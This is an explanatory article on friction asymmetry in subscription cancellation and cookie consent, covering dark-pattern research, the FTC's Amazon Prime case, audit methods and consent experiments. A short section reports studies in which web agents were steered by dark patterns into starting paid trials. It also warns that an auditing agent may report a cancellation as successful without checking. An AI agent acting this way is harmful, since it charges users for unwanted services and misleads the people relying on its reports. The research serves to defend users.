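# Friction Asymmetry in Consent and Cancellation, and How AI Interfaces and Agents Exploit It or Are Steered by It

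## What friction asymmetry is

Friction asymmetry is a difference in effort between two opposite actions that a company offers the same person, such as joining a subscription and leaving it, or accepting online tracking and refusing it. The easier action usually brings the company money or data. Designers, behavioural economists and consumer lawyers have all studied the practice, mostly under other names, and regulators in the United States and Europe have written rules against parts of it. Companies now use AI to deal with their customers, and customers use it to deal with companies' websites.

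Friction is the effort an action takes, including steps, time, information that the company demands, interruptions, waiting, and changes of channel, such as the move from a website to the post. Friction asymmetry is the difference in friction between two opposing actions, such as joining and leaving. In an early example from August 2010, people could join the American gym chain LA Fitness through a quick form on its website but could leave only by post, according to the *Roach Motel* page of the website Dark Patterns. Leaving meant writing a letter, finding an address and waiting some days. Joining is the favoured action because the company gains from it, and leaving is the disfavoured action. These labels reflect only the company's interest, since someone who wants to use the gym also gains from joining.

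Friction asymmetry depends on the difference in effort between opposing choices, such as accepting and refusing, rather than on the total effort. A bank that requires a signed letter both to open an account and to close it imposes a lot of friction but hardly any asymmetry. A cookie notice can be very asymmetric even though it takes only seconds. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021), a review of dark pattern research, reproduces a notice from the news site HuffPost that let users accept tracking with a single "OK" but made them go through seven screens to refuse.

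### Where the ideas come from

The designer Harry Brignull launched the Dark Patterns website in 2010 and coined the term "dark pattern" for an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. One type is the "roach motel", which is easy to get into and hard to get out of. Deceptive Patterns' *Chapter 19* explains that the name comes from a pest-control trap. The original page follows a reader who tries to stop paying for the British edition of *Wired*. A site search for "unsubscribe" returns nothing. The magazine menu has a link to subscribe but none to unsubscribe, and small print under the subscription form says "you can cancel at any time" but not how. "Manage your subscription" leads to a page that only allows renewal, so the reader ends up writing an email. No single step is difficult, but according to the page, many people were likely to drop out along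 the way.

Brignull's site, Deceptive Patterns, now calls the pattern by a plainer name, *Hard to cancel*. Researchers treat it as a type of obstruction, a class of designs that make an action harder than it needs to be in order to discourage people from taking it. *Staying at the Roach Motel* (Sheil, Acar and colleagues, 2024) takes this definition from earlier work by Gray and colleagues and applies it to newspaper subscriptions.

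*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) introduced a more systematic vocabulary. The study covered about 11,000 shopping websites and described the designs it found by five traits: asymmetric (putting unequal burdens on the user's choices), covert, deceptive, information-hiding, and restrictive (reducing the choices available). The paper classes all 31 of its hard-to-cancel cases as restrictive rather than asymmetric, because a footnote limits "asymmetric" to explicit choices within the interface. A website that takes sign-ups online but cancellations only by telephone has no cancel button to compare with the join button. Friction asymmetry is a broader term that covers both a refusal option hidden behind a menu and a cancellation option missing from the website.

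Friction asymmetry doesn't require a lie. Some of the 31 sites disclosed before purchase that customers would have to call customer service to cancel. Several well-known definitions of dark patterns require trickery or deception, but *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* points out that obstruction can be "entirely truthful with users". The same review compared 19 definitions and found no element that all of them shared. For someone judging a cancellation process, it is therefore safer to name the specific trait that fits than to call the process a dark pattern.

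Economists came to the subject through the "nudge", an idea popularised by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. A nudge arranges a choice in a way that steers people but leaves them free to do otherwise, and automatic enrolment in a pension is the standard example. Thaler (2018), in *Nudge, not sludge*, used "sludge" to mean "nudging for evil". He later gave its two features as "friction and bad intentions" in Quartz's *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*. Sunstein (2018), in *Sludge and Ordeals*, used the word more neutrally, for friction that people meet when they want to go in one direction or another, and accepted that some of it does them good. Sunstein (2020), in *Sludge Audits*, narrowed the definition to "excessive or unjustified frictions".

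In *What is sludge?*, Newall (2022) objects that a campaign against sludge makes little sense if sludge is sometimes good, and that a definition based on friction leaves out other harmful designs, such as gambling sites that suggest enormous deposit limits. Newall would prefer the word to cover every technique that leaves people worse off by their own standards. For consent and cancellation, the 2020 wording seems more useful because it separates the amount of friction, which anyone can count, from whether that friction is justified.

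A company can create friction asymmetry by making it harder to cancel or easier to sign up, for instance with a free trial that starts at one click. *Sludge and transaction costs* (Shahab and Lades, 2021) distinguishes sludge, which makes good decisions harder, from "dark nudging", which makes bad ones easier. Anyone who inspects only the cancellation page will miss the dark nudging at sign-up.

### Why small costs matter

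People keep paying for months to avoid ten minutes of clicking. Sunstein points to inertia, procrastination and present bias, the tendency to give a nuisance today more weight than a larger benefit later. A rational customer might also abandon a cancellation if the effort outweighed the savings, but that can hardly explain months of charges when cancelling takes so little time.

In an experiment by Joshua Tasoff and Robert Letzler, which Sunstein describes, people greatly overestimated how likely they were to send in a form to collect money. They had 30 days and put their chance of doing it at about 80%, but only 31% did. Telling another group that fewer than a third of earlier participants had sent the form had no effect, and neither did two reminders. Removing the requirement to print and sign a certification page raised redemption to about 54%, an increase of some 23 percentage points.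 Participants in every group still put their chance at about 80%.

The rebate percentages do not apply to subscriptions, where the customer has to stop a charge rather than collect money. But the forecasting error plausibly does apply. A customer who takes a free trial, confident of cancelling before the first payment, is making much the same prediction as the people with the rebate forms.

Defaults, the outcomes when a person does nothing, can have even stronger effects. Peter Bergman and Todd Rogers studied text-message alerts that tell parents how their children are doing at school. Enrolment was about 1% when parents had to sign up, about 8% when signing up was simpler, and 96% when parents were enrolled automatically. The rise from 1% to 8% came from reducing friction, while the rise to 96% came from changing what happened when parents did nothing. Sunstein adds that most such changes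 have smaller effects.

Some people also have less attention to spare than others. Sunstein expects friction to weigh most on those who are busy, poor, disabled or elderly. A 2017 survey by the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, cited by Sheil and colleagues, found people with mental health problems three times as likely to avoid cancelling when it required a phone call. In the same survey, 21% of participants said they were inclined to put off cancelling a service they no longer wanted, and participants mentioned fearing that the company would pressure them to stay. An average across customers will not show how much harder a phone call is for some of them.

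### When doing nothing counts as agreement

Inertia becomes a source of revenue under what American law calls a negative option. The FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), a notice from the US consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission, defines this as any sales term that lets a seller treat a customer's silence, or failure to act, as acceptance of an offer. It comes in four forms:

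- In a prenotification plan, such as a book-of-the-month club, the seller announces each item and then ships it and charges for it unless the customer declines.
- In a continuity plan the customer agrees in advance to regular deliveries, of bottled water for example, until further notice.
- In an automatic renewal the seller extends an expiring subscription and charges for the new term.
- In a free-to-pay offer, or one with a nominal first fee, full charges begin when the trial ends.

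A negative option is asymmetric even before anyone designs a cancellation page, because staying requires nothing, while even a one-click exit requires the customer to remember the subscription, decide against it and find the button. That alone does not make the arrangement abusive. Few people want to reorder their drinking water every week, and the FTC acknowledges that negative options can substantially benefit both buyers and sellers. It objects to sellers who disclose too little, charge without consent, or make cancellation difficult or impossible.

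Difficult cancellation keeps customers who have already decided to leave, whereas the default keeps those who have not got round to deciding.

### Friction that protects

Some friction is meant to benefit the person it slows down. Sunstein gives four possible justifications: checking that people are entitled to what they ask for, guarding them against their own impulses, asking for information openly instead of collecting it without their knowledge, and directing scarce benefits to those who need them most. A prompt that asks whether you are sure you want to delete a file is an everyday example. Legislators do the same for weightier decisions. California makes gun buyers wait ten days, and in Massachusetts a divorce becomes final only 90 days after the first judgment. Both rules deliberately and openly make one action much harder than its opposite, so an asymmetry is a reason to look closer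 but doesn't by itself show that a design is exploitative.

We can mostly tell protective friction from manipulative friction by asking whom it serves and whether the company would apply the same check in the other direction.

A confirmation screen before a large payment passes easily because it protects the payer from mistakes and theft, and it slows down an action that benefits the seller. Requiring a phone call to cancel a subscription that began online does badly on both counts. The company took the customer's card details without a conversation, so it evidently does not need one to identify a customer or record a decision.

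An identity check before account deletion is harder to judge, because it protects the account holder from a stranger with a stolen password, who could otherwise destroy years of photographs or messages. The fair comparison is with actions of similar risk rather than with signing up, since a new customer has no account to protect. If a company demands a passport scan for deletion but lets the same user change the password or spend money from a stored card after an ordinary login, it will struggle to explain the difference.

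An "Are you sure?" prompt is even harder to judge, because the wording is the same whether it protects customers or obstructs them. Sunstein counts such a prompt before the cancellation of a recent order among the burdens that "can be a blessing". One prompt that states what the customer will lose, and when, can prevent a mistake. It is difficult to defend four in a row on that basis when each includes a retention offer (a discount, a pause or another alternative to cancelling), particularly if the company asked for no similar confirmation before it took the first payment.

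Unlike Thaler's "bad intentions" criterion, the test doesn't require proof of motive, which outsiders rarely have. It doesn't settle how much friction is justified, since a good reason for one check does not justify ten. Sunstein proposes weighing costs against benefits in each case, and suspects that most defences of sludge are "more attractive in principle than in practice".

### The two roles of AI

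Company-side AI is any AI system a business uses to deal with its customers. It may be a chatbot that receives cancellation requests, a voice system that answers the phone, or a model that picks the retention offer each customer sees. It may also shape the page itself. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, warned in Stanford HAI's *Can't Unsubscribe?* (2021) that companies use machine learning to generate and test thousands of versions of an advertisement or interface, and that models optimising for clicks are likely to settle on coercive versions because those sell. King presented this as likely but gave no measurements. If King is right, obstruction can arise without any designer intending it, and the eight definitions in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* that require intent might not cover it.

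A user's agent is an AI system that operates websites or services on the user's behalf. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined how such agents work and found a common three-stage cycle.

1. **Observe.** The agent collects the state of the browser: a screenshot, the page's HTML code, or its accessibility tree, a shortened version of the page that browsers produce for screen readers and similar aids. Software often condenses this material before the next stage.
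2. **Plan.** The agent combines the observation with the user's goal and some standing instructions in a prompt, and sends it to a large language model, which returns the next action.
3. **Act.** Browser-automation software carries out that action, for example a click, a scroll or some typing. The cycle then starts again, until the model judges the goal complete.

Friction affects an AI agent differently than it affects a person. A tired person may give up at the fifth screen, but for an agent that screen is one more step that takes a little time and computing. Each step is also another chance to misread the page, and how the agent reads it depends on what reaches the model. Software that condenses the HTML may drop a faint grey "no thanks", while an accessibility tree may list it with the same prominence as the bright button beside it. A compulsory phone call is merely unpleasant for most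 people, but it stops an agent that can only use a browser.

Patience also doesn't help an agent that picks the wrong button. In tests by Ersoy and colleagues, agents fell for a single dark pattern 41% of the time on average. They give the example of a pop-up on a shopping site, with a large blue button that starts a 30-day free trial and a small "x" that closes the window. An agent sent to the site for something else may press the blue button just to get past the pop-up. Because the trial is a negative option, charges begin a month later on the card of a user who never saw the offer.

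## How to measure friction in both directions

To measure friction asymmetry, an auditor carries out both actions, writes down what each one cost and compares the two lists. A screen recorder, a spreadsheet and a payment card with a low limit are enough for a first attempt. The work goes in this order:

1. Choose two actions that undo each other. Joining a subscription pairs with ending it rather than pausing it, and accepting all tracking pairs with refusing all of it rather than opening a settings menu.
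2. Start both from comparable states, with the same device, browser and login status. Fix the starting screen before counting. A count from the homepage includes the search for the right link, while a count from the page that presents the choice leaves the search out.
3. Record every screen until the company confirms the result, and keep the emails that follow. For a phone call, note its length, the time on hold and the questions asked.
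4. Count each cost separately: steps, active time, waiting, required information, interruptions (such as surveys, offers and warnings) and changes of channel.
5. Repeat the exercise on a phone, from other countries or states, and with other accounts.

A simple notation keeps the results comparable. Each action *a* has a list of costs:

C(*a*) = (steps, time, waiting, information, interruptions, channel changes)

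For each cost *k*, the ratio is:

R*ₖ* = C*ₖ*(disfavoured action) ÷ C*ₖ*(favoured action)

Suppose joining takes three clicks and two minutes with no interruptions, and leaving takes six clicks and five minutes with two interruptions. The click ratio is 2 and the time ratio is 2.5. The interruption ratio is undefined because it would divide by zero, so the auditor reports the raw counts, 0 and 2. The auditor should report raw figures beside the other ratios too, because going from one click to two gives the same ratio as going from ten to twenty, but customers will hardly notice one extra click.

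### Amazon Prime

Prime is Amazon's paid membership for fast delivery, video and other services. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) describes the process, which Amazon called "Iliad", through which American members could cancel between 2016 and about April 2023. Customers could join with one or two clicks. Cancelling on a computer took at least six, across four pages with fifteen options, which gives a click ratio of between 3 and 6.

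To cancel, a member had to open the Prime page from a long account menu, click "Manage Membership" and then click "End Membership", which only opened the Iliad cancellation process. The first Iliad page reviewed the member's use of Prime and advertised its services, and the second offered other payment plans and discounts. Each required a click on "Continue to Cancel". The third page had five options. The fourth option turned off renewal at the end of the billing period, which many people would also count as cancelling, but only the fifth, "End Now", ended the membership at once. Members saw "Remind Me Later" four times, and clicking it took them out of the process with the membership intact.

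Friction varied by device. On a phone, canceling took at least eight clicks over eight pages. People could join through a Fire TV but could not cancel on it, so they had to use Iliad on another device or contact customer service.

The FTC's two click counts start from different places. The six clicks to cancel are counted from the Amazon homepage, but most new members joined during checkout, where Amazon showed them the offer while they were already buying something. Counted from the first Iliad page, cancelling took three clicks, and the ratio of clicks to cancel to clicks to join falls to between 1.5 and 3. The homepage count seems closer to what customers faced, since Amazon showed shoppers the offer but members had to look for the way to cancel. An auditor should still publish both the homepage and Iliad counts.

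Published counts for Prime also conflict, partly because they describe different versions. The FTC's count of four pages includes the Prime page that comes before Iliad's three. Amazon shortened the American process in spring 2023, and MediaPost, a marketing trade publication, reports that the FTC counted five clicks on a computer and six on a phone for the new version. Sheil and colleagues note that Amazon agreed in July 2022 to a two-click cancellation process in the European Union. Researchers therefore need to record the device, place and date with any count.

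The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) quotes an internal Amazon document that gave Iliad's goal as improving the company's ability to "retain members who attempt to cancel their membership". The FTC alleged that Amazon judged Iliad by the number of cancellations it prevented, but the public complaint redacts the share of members who started cancelling but did not finish. The only public percentage comes second-hand from Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime*, which reports that internal documents obtained by the news site Insider showed cancellations falling by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

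The court also described evidence that many people who entered Iliad and failed to cancel used no Prime benefits for the next 90 days. Those who failed to cancel also hadn't clicked a button to keep the membership. This behavior is hard to explain if Iliad's offers had simply persuaded them to stay.

According to the FTC, an internal Amazon working group told executives in December 2020 that customers were abandoning Iliad, the company's cancellation process, because they mistakenly believed they had already cancelled. The button on the first Iliad page had at times read "Cancel My Benefits", although it led only to the next page. Amazon changed the label to "Continue to Cancel" in 2021, after the European Commission raised concerns, but did not make the change in the United States until October 2022. The new label made the process clearer without changing the number of clicks.

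Amazon disputed the FTC's account with evidence that customers could find, understand and complete Iliad, that other digital memberships had similar processes, and that members could also cancel by phone, online chat, email or a help page. The FTC answered that members very rarely used those routes. On 17 September 2025 the US District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled that a trial must decide whether cancelling was "simple", as the federal law on online subscriptions requires.

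Amazon settled first, agreeing later that month to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or deferred cancellation had affected 35 million consumers. Because that figure combines sign-up and cancellation, it does not measure Iliad's effect. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

The settlement requires Amazon to let customers cancel by the method they used to join, through a process that is not difficult, costly or time-consuming. An auditor can check the method fairly easily, but the other requirements are open to argument. The privacy group EPIC complained in *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* that the settlement does not clearly define a "simple mechanism".

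### News subscriptions in four countries

A court case gives a detailed picture of one company. To compare companies and places, Sheil and colleagues took out and cancelled subscriptions to popular news sites in January and February 2023. They invented five customers, one each in Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Texas and California, and used a VPN to make each one appear to connect from that place. Each customer tried up to ten news sites from their own country, and the three Europeans also tried the American ones.

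The team recorded the screen and paid with a virtual card. They attempted 80 subscriptions and completed 67, across 34 sites. The other 13 failed for reasons such as a site rejecting the card or requiring a real postal address.

The figures below cover customers who subscribed to sites in their own country. The click counts are averages from the study, and each ratio is one average divided by the other.

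| Customer's location | Clicks to subscribe | Clicks to cancel | Ratio | Sites that required a phone call | Sites that made a retention offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4.1 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 0 of 8 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 3.0 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 1 of 9 | 56% |
| United Kingdom | 3.3 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 1 of 8 | 50% |
| Texas | 3.5 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 1 of 9 | 78% |
| California | 3.5 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 0 of 9 | 78% |

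Cancelling took more clicks than subscribing on average everywhere, but the gap was modest, and some sites had none. Three of the eight German sites required no more clicks to cancel than to subscribe, and one of them, Kieler Nachrichten, required fewer. Bloomberg was at the other end, with American customers needing three clicks to subscribe and ten to cancel through a chatbot.

The average click counts for cancelling omit the hardest cancellations, those that required a phone call, because a call has no clicks to count. In Texas, the *Wall Street Journal* took five clicks to join and a call to cancel, so it is excluded from the state's average of 6.0. In California, it took five clicks to join and five to cancel, so it is included. Of the other eight American sites, only Substack, a newsletter platform, had a different click count in the two states, with five clicks to cancel in Texas and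 three in California.

California required online cancellation for subscriptions that began online, while Texas had no comparable rule, so the *Journal*'s behaviour looks like a response to the law. The *Journal*'s owner, Dow Jones, evidently had the means to offer online cancellation in Texas, since it already did so for *Barron's*. However, Sheil and colleagues say they cannot attribute the overall differences between places to regulation, because market conditions may also have played a part. They also studied only popular news sites, which may attract more scrutiny than a small gym or a dating app.

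### What click counts leave out

Sheil and colleagues counted only the clicks that moved a customer to the next page or task, leaving out clicks for creating an account and for choosing survey answers from a menu. These rules are reasonable, but they affect the result. The count for The Daily Wire, an American news site, is nearly even, at three clicks to subscribe and four to cancel, but cancelling also required customers to answer three survey questions and type "CONFIRM".

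Wording and prominence can also make one process harder than another with the same number of steps. The *Financial Times* showed a departing customer a page with a yearly subscription already selected and a button that read "Confirm change". Pressing it bought the yearly subscription, and the button that cancelled was at the bottom of the page. *Rheinische Post*, a German newspaper, made its "Manage subscription" button yellow and its "Cancel subscription" button white on one page, then swapped the colours on the next, so someone who kept pressing the white button would leave the process without cancelling. The *Washington Post* instead made "Continue to cancel" the more prominent choice. An auditor should save a screenshot of each choice and note which option stands out and whether its label matches what it does.

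Combining everything into a single friction score requires the auditor to decide how much each measurement counts. Cancelling Bloomberg took ten clicks, while cancelling the *Wall Street Journal* in Texas took a phone call of no more than three minutes. If a call counts as five clicks, Bloomberg is harder to leave, but if it counts as twenty, the *Journal* is. Neither weight is correct for everyone. Sheil and colleagues found most of their calls straightforward, and the phone number was often easier to find than an unsubscribe button, but they point out that a compulsory call can be an insurmountable obstacle for someone with a hearing impairment.

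Waiting also burdens some people more than others. The researchers spent ten minutes on hold with the Dutch newspaper NRC. Some people could do other work during that wait, but others could not spare the time.

Publishing the full list of friction measurements lets readers apply their own weights. A regulator that needs a ranking, perhaps to decide which company to investigate first, should state its weights and check whether reasonable changes to them change the order.

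### Automated measurement

Sheil and colleagues spent about two person-months on 67 subscriptions. Software can cover far more sites, but each tool has blind spots that bias its results in a predictable direction.

The 2019 crawl by Mathur and colleagues is an early example of measuring dark patterns at scale. Their crawler, a program that visits websites automatically, looked for product pages, added items to the cart and went to the checkout, as a shopper would. It collected text from about 53,000 product pages on some 11,000 sites. Other software grouped similar pieces of text, and the researchers read through the groups for dark patterns. They found 1,818 examples on 1,254 sites, about 11% of the sites crawled.

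"Dark Patterns at Scale" describes its counts as a lower bound, because the method examined only text on a sample of pages and so missed designs that rely on colour or layout. The undercount is likely to be much worse for cancellation. A crawler that doesn't subscribe never reaches the account page, the retention offers or the instruction to telephone, so it can detect a difficult exit only if the site mentions it before purchase. The 31 hard-to-cancel cases in the study are therefore weak evidence of how common difficult cancellation was on the 11,000 sites.

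Consent notices are easier to test with a crawler because they usually appear on the first visit, without a login or a payment. The crawler can load the page in a fresh browser and accept, then load it in another fresh browser and refuse. It can count the screens each choice takes and check which cookies the site sets afterwards.

A crawler's errors tend to exaggerate the asymmetry. "Accept all" is usually a large button with standard wording, while the option to refuse may be a faint link with an unusual label, which the crawler is more likely to miss. If 600 of 1,000 sites offer refusal on the first screen and the crawler recognises 90% of those options, it will wrongly count 60 sites as not offering refusal there.

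To find out how often this happens, the auditor needs people to label a random sample of the same sites by hand. The auditor can then calculate recall, the share of real refusal options that the crawler found, and precision, the share of its finds that were refusal options. A study that reports only overall accuracy can hide poor recall, particularly if most sites in the sample have no refusal option.

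AI agents may be able to fill the gap that the 2019 crawler left. An agent can read an unfamiliar page and choose what to click, so it could start a subscription with a virtual card and then try to cancel it. But it could overstate the difficulty of cancelling by missing a link that most people would find, or understate it by pressing "Cancel My Benefits" and reporting success without noticing that another page follows.

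Manipulative designs can also steer the auditing agent, as they steered the agents that Ersoy and colleagues tested. A person should therefore replay a sample of the recordings of both successful and failed attempts.

The agent's report is not enough to establish that a cancellation worked. A safer test than looking for a confirmation email is to keep the virtual card open past the next billing date and see whether the company tries to charge it. Among the sites that Sheil and colleagues studied, only 89% of the American and 92% of the European ones sent a confirmation email, so a tool that treated a missing email as a failed cancellation would have been wrong about roughly one site in ten.

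An automated audit should also report the sites where it could not subscribe, because leaving them out of the total would overstate its coverage. Sheil and colleagues failed to subscribe in 13 of their 80 attempts. All five of their invented customers failed to join the *Los Angeles Times*, possibly because of the VPN.

### When customers see different versions

Even a careful audit can miss a difficult process that the company does not show the auditor. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington found that Amazon personalised one of its main Prime sign-up pages based on factors including a customer's previous dealings with the company and the items in the shopping cart. An auditor who declines the offer once may therefore see a different page next time.

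Cancellation can vary in the same way. According to the FTC, a 2021 internal Amazon memo raised the option of simplifying Iliad for some members "while taking others through a longer path". The executives made no changes at the time. If they had adopted the idea, an auditor with a new, rarely used account might have seen only the short version.

The date of an audit also affects what it finds. In September 2020 Amazon made a Prime sign-up page clearer, with a proper "No thanks" button and a visible price. Subscriptions fell, and executives decided within months to reverse the changes. An audit in October 2020 would have found a fairer page than one after the reversal, and neither would have shown that Amazon had tried both versions.

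Repeating an audit helps if the company runs an A/B test, showing customers different designs at random and comparing the results. If one departing customer in ten gets a longer process, a single audit has a 90% chance of missing it, and the chance that *n* independent audits all miss it is 0.9ⁿ. It takes 29 audits to bring that chance below 5%.

If the company assigns versions by customer history, though, even a thousand new accounts may all get the same version. The auditor then needs pairs of accounts that differ in one respect, such as length of membership, recent use or a past attempt to cancel, and should test both accounts in a pair at about the same time. Old accounts take a long time to create, so recordings from real customers are a useful supplement. A regulator with the power to demand documents can also ask the company for every version it has shown, the rule that assigned customers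 to each one, and the share of customers in each who started to cancel and finished.

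## How to estimate the effect on consent

An auditor who has counted the clicks on a cookie notice knows how unequal the two choices are, but not how many people choose differently as a result. Finding that out takes an experiment. The researcher gives everyone the same options and the same explanation, and lets chance decide who can refuse as easily as accept and who has to work harder to refuse. Because chance picked the two groups, their views on tracking should be similar on average, and the effect of the extra effort is the difference in acceptance:

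Effect = P(accept | refusing takes more effort) − P(accept | equal effort)

Suppose 60% of people accept when accepting and refusing take equal effort, and 75% accept when refusing takes an extra screen. The extra screen has raised acceptance by 15 people in 100, but it has not necessarily harmed that many, because some of them may barely have cared. To judge harm, the researcher also needs evidence of what people wanted other than their clicks. The researcher should also count people who close the notice, ignore it or leave, since a website may treat some of them as having agreed.

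### Moving the refusal to a second screen

Three experiments used designs close to this one. Each compared a notice that let people accept or refuse on the first screen with one that made them open another screen to refuse.

For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues recruited 40 people in the United States. A browser extension added consent notices to the websites they visited as they browsed normally, and each person saw every design at least four times. Most participants were young and university-educated, and the researchers found them mainly through a computer science mailing list.

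*The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment run with the French data protection authority on a much larger sample of 3,947 people in France. Participants looked up product details on three invented shopping sites, which the researchers described as real. Each participant saw one of six notices, chosen at random, on the first two sites.

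Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, tested consent notices on real websites with 563 American adults. Their browser extension showed a randomly chosen notice when a participant reached a new site. Where the site's own software allowed it, the extension passed on the participant's answer, so a refusal could stop tracking. Participants first visited 20 sites the researchers chose, then browsed as usual for a week.

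| Experiment | Outcome | Result of moving the refusal to a second screen |
|---|---|---|
| Nouwens and colleagues | Accepting all | Up 22 to 23 percentage points |
| Bielova and colleagues | Refusing or choosing individual settings | Down from 17% to 4% |
| Farronato and colleagues, assigned sites | Refusing all | Down from 24% to about 6% |
| Farronato and colleagues, normal browsing | Refusing all | Down from 14% to about 5% |

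Refusal rates started at widely different levels, but the proportional drop was similar in the two larger experiments. Moving the refusal option to a second screen cut refusals by roughly three-quarters in France and on the assigned American sites, and by about two-thirds in normal browsing. The French participants who refused on the second screen took up to 17 seconds, while people shown the neutral notice spent about four seconds on average.

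An earlier study, *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021), tested obstruction among other designs. Bielova and colleagues report, however, that obstruction had no statistically significant effect on the 228 British users in that comparison. A sample that small can easily miss a real effect, so the larger experiments deserve more weight.

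On the assigned sites, Farronato and colleagues found that refusals fell by 17.8 percentage points while acceptances rose by only 8.3. Most of the difference came from participants who closed the notice or picked individual categories of cookies. The fall in refusals alone therefore overstates how many people the design pushed into clicking "Accept".

None of the three experiments completely isolates the effect of effort, because moving the refusal button also hides it. Some participants in Nouwens and colleagues' experiment felt that the notice had "forced them to accept", although they could have refused on the second page. A cleaner test would keep a "Reject all" button on the first screen and have it lead to an extra page. The existing estimates are good evidence about real cookie notices, which usually hide the refusal button as well as adding a click, but weaker evidence about a process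 that is tedious yet easy to see.

An experiment that shows the same person several designs may also understate the difference between them, because habits formed with one notice can carry over to the next. Bielova and colleagues showed everyone the neutral notice on the third shopping site. Among people who had seen only neutral notices, 19% refused or chose individual settings, compared with 10% of those who had twice seen a notice with the refusal on the second screen. This French study lasted about seven minutes on average, too short to show how long the habit persists. Both American experiments showed each person several designs, although Farronato and colleagues found no carry-over in pilot tests.

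### Colours, labels and ticked boxes

Experiments that vary colour but not the number of clicks suggest that companies gain little from colour. In France, 18% refused or chose individual settings when the accept button was highlighted, compared with 17% with the neutral notice, which was not a significant difference. Farronato and colleagues found that placing the accept option at the top raised acceptance by 3.8 percentage points in normal browsing, and that also greying out the other options had no detectable further effect.

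Highlighting the refusal button instead doubled the French rate to 34%. Bielova and colleagues suspect that people already accept by habit, so highlighting the accept button has little further effect. Half of those who accepted gave habit as a reason.

Wording had a larger effect than colour. When the buttons read "Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked", 47% of French participants refused or chose individual settings. In *Okay whatever*, Habib, Li and colleagues (2022) tested 12 notices on 1,109 people. According to Bielova and colleagues, they found no significant difference between buttons labelled "accept" and "decline" and buttons with the more specific labels "accept all" and "necessary-only". Unlike those labels, the French ones named a consequence. If an experiment changes such a label and adds a click at the same time, researchers cannot tell which change mattered.

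Pre-ticked boxes are harder to interpret because they change both the default and the effort required. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) studied 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website across three experiments. One notice listed categories of cookies with a box for each. Among visitors who submitted a decision, 83.55% accepted every category when the boxes were pre-ticked, compared with 0.16% when they were empty.

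That 83-point gap is too large to attribute to effort. With ticked boxes, accepting everything takes one click on "Submit" and refusing takes several. With empty boxes, the reverse is true. The experiment therefore compares two opposite asymmetries with different defaults, and has no equal-effort version. The percentages also exclude the many visitors who did nothing. Among all visitors, about 30% of phone users and 10% of computer users accepted everything when the boxes were ticked.

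In the same experiment, Utz and colleagues found some evidence that people will make extra clicks to refuse. Refusal rates on the longer notices were close to those on a notice with just "Accept" and "Decline", even though refusing on the longer ones could take five or six more clicks. This seems to contradict the experiments that moved the refusal to a second screen. A plausible explanation is that the German notices displayed all their boxes on the first screen, so visitors could see exactly how to refuse. The comparison is only suggestive because the notices also differed in length and content.

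### Declining a paid service

Accepting cookies costs no money, and people might resist a design more when their money is at stake. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019) tested this with an identity-theft protection plan and a representative sample of Americans. They told all participants that they were already enrolled in the plan, then varied what participants had to do to decline it. Participants believed they would have to pay, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, but the researchers never charged them and explained the deception afterwards.

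Strahilevitz (2022) gives the acceptance rates in two forms:

| Design | Accepted, among those who finished | Accepted, counting drop-outs as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

The two columns differ because some people abandoned the experiment. The fall from 42% to 37% implies that roughly one in eight people who saw the aggressive design left before the end. Leaving out people who quit in annoyance makes the design look more effective than it was, so the second column is the better estimate.

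The aggressive design also angered people more than the mild one, according to the University of Chicago Law School. The mild version may well be more profitable for a company that wants to keep its customers, since it more than doubled acceptance with less backlash.

Effort accounts for only part of these increases. Everyone started out enrolled, so the default cannot explain the differences between the groups, but the designs varied in more than the number of steps. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that hidden information and trick questions were effective, as was obstruction. The acceptance rate does not separate people who misread a trick question from people who lost patience after several screens.

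Less educated participants were more susceptible to the dark patterns. In the control group, Strahilevitz reports, education had no significant correlation with the decision, which suggests that less educated people did not simply want the plan more. Comparing acceptance rates between education groups would not be enough to show this. In the cookie experiment, Farronato and colleagues estimated that people with a degree were less likely to be strong supporters of data sharing, so a raw gap in consent could partly reflect taste. To find out who is vulnerable, a researcher should calculate the effect of the design within each group and then compare the effects:

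Difference in vulnerability = Effect(less educated) − Effect(more educated)

### Do people mind being tracked?

A company accused of manipulating consent may answer that most of its users don't mind tracking, and field evidence supports this answer. Farronato and colleagues put all the options on the first screen, made refusing as easy as accepting, and did not steer people towards acceptance. Under these conditions, 65% of participants accepted all cookies on the assigned sites and 61% did in normal browsing.

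Counting people who closed the notice hardly changes the result. In a survey at the end of the experiment, 52.2% of participants thought that closing a notice refused cookies and 21.7% thought that it accepted them. The researchers used these beliefs to assign a choice to people who closed the notice, and estimated that 62% to 63% of all participants meant to accept and 30% meant to refuse. A consent rate of 60% is therefore not by itself a sign of manipulation.

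Still, equal effort doesn't guarantee that people choose what they want. In France, 83% accepted when shown the neutral notice, although 31% of all participants later said they were not comfortable sharing their data in any way. Only 48% of those who accepted were satisfied with their choice, compared with 78% of those who refused. Some people may also misunderstand what refusal does. Of 94 people who told Utz and colleagues what they expected to happen if they declined, 45 thought they would lose access to the site or parts of it would stop working.

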